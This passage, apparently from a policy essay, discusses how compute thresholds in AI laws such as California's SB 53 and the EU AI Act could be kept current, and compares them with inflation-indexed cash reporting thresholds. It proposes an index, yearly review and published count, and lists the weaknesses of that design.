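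Even a prompt recommendation may take a year to have any effect. If the legislature passed a bill in 2027, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028, about 27 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year over those 27 months, they would end up nearly 40 times as large. If they grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have, they would end up about eight times as large.

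The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when needed but sets no deadline for doing so. It does require an evaluation of the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases by a factor of 625 in four years, so a review on that schedule could not keep a compute threshold current. The Commission does not appear to have published the results of any review of the threshold.

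The Commission's power to change the number also has a time limit. The Act grants it for five years from August 2024, then extends it automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Unlike an ordinary sunset clause, which ends a power unless someone renews it, this arrangement keeps the power from lapsing through inattention, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to use it.

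The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the threshold erodes. In the three years between paperwork renewals, inflation of 4% a year lowers the $10,000 threshold by about 11% in real terms. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a compute threshold falls by the same share relative to them in less than four weeks. No legislature can reconsider a number every month, so reviews alone are a poor fit for compute.

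### An index, a review date and a published count

The three remedies could be combined to offset one another's weaknesses. An index would move the threshold by default. Once a year, the regulator would publish the number of cases above the threshold and decide whether to override the index. It would have to publish its reasons for any override. The override would lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed it, but the duty to report would never lapse. Under MIRI's draft treaty, emergency changes to the compute limits would lapse in a similar way.

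For cash, the default might be the inflation adjustment in the two bills before Congress, so the threshold would rise with inflation unless the Treasury acted. If the Treasury thought that the next adjustment would hurt investigations, it could keep the threshold where it was, but it would have to publish how many reports institutions had filed and how many of them agencies had opened.

A two-tier version for AI would index only the threshold for the expensive duties. The yearly count would list the models and developers above each threshold, and how many of those models had turned out to pose no systemic risk. Legislators could also name a range when they pass the law, such as the 5 to 15 developers that the EU safety code's drafters had in mind. If the count left that range, the regulator would have to change the threshold or explain why it was keeping it.

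This design has several weaknesses:

- **The default may suit the regulator.** The Treasury would probably dislike a rising cash threshold and so have a reason to do the review. An AI regulator with too few staff might be glad to have fewer models to supervise, and let the threshold rise even when tests suggested that it shouldn't.
- **The count depends on honest reporting.** A developer that wrongly puts its training run just below 10^25 is missing from the count.
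- **A count measures coverage, not danger.** Twelve developers may be too many or too few, depending on what their models can do.
- **Reviews can become routine.** FinCEN's border orders repeated the same justification for a year and a half. A regulator could renew its override every year in the same way, unless a court or a legislature was willing to reject a decision with no new evidence behind it.
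- **Businesses have to follow a moving number.** Banks can reprogram their systems every few years without much trouble, but an AI developer plans a large training run many months ahead. It would need to know which threshold applied when it started, so the regulator would have to announce overrides early, before it had the latest count.
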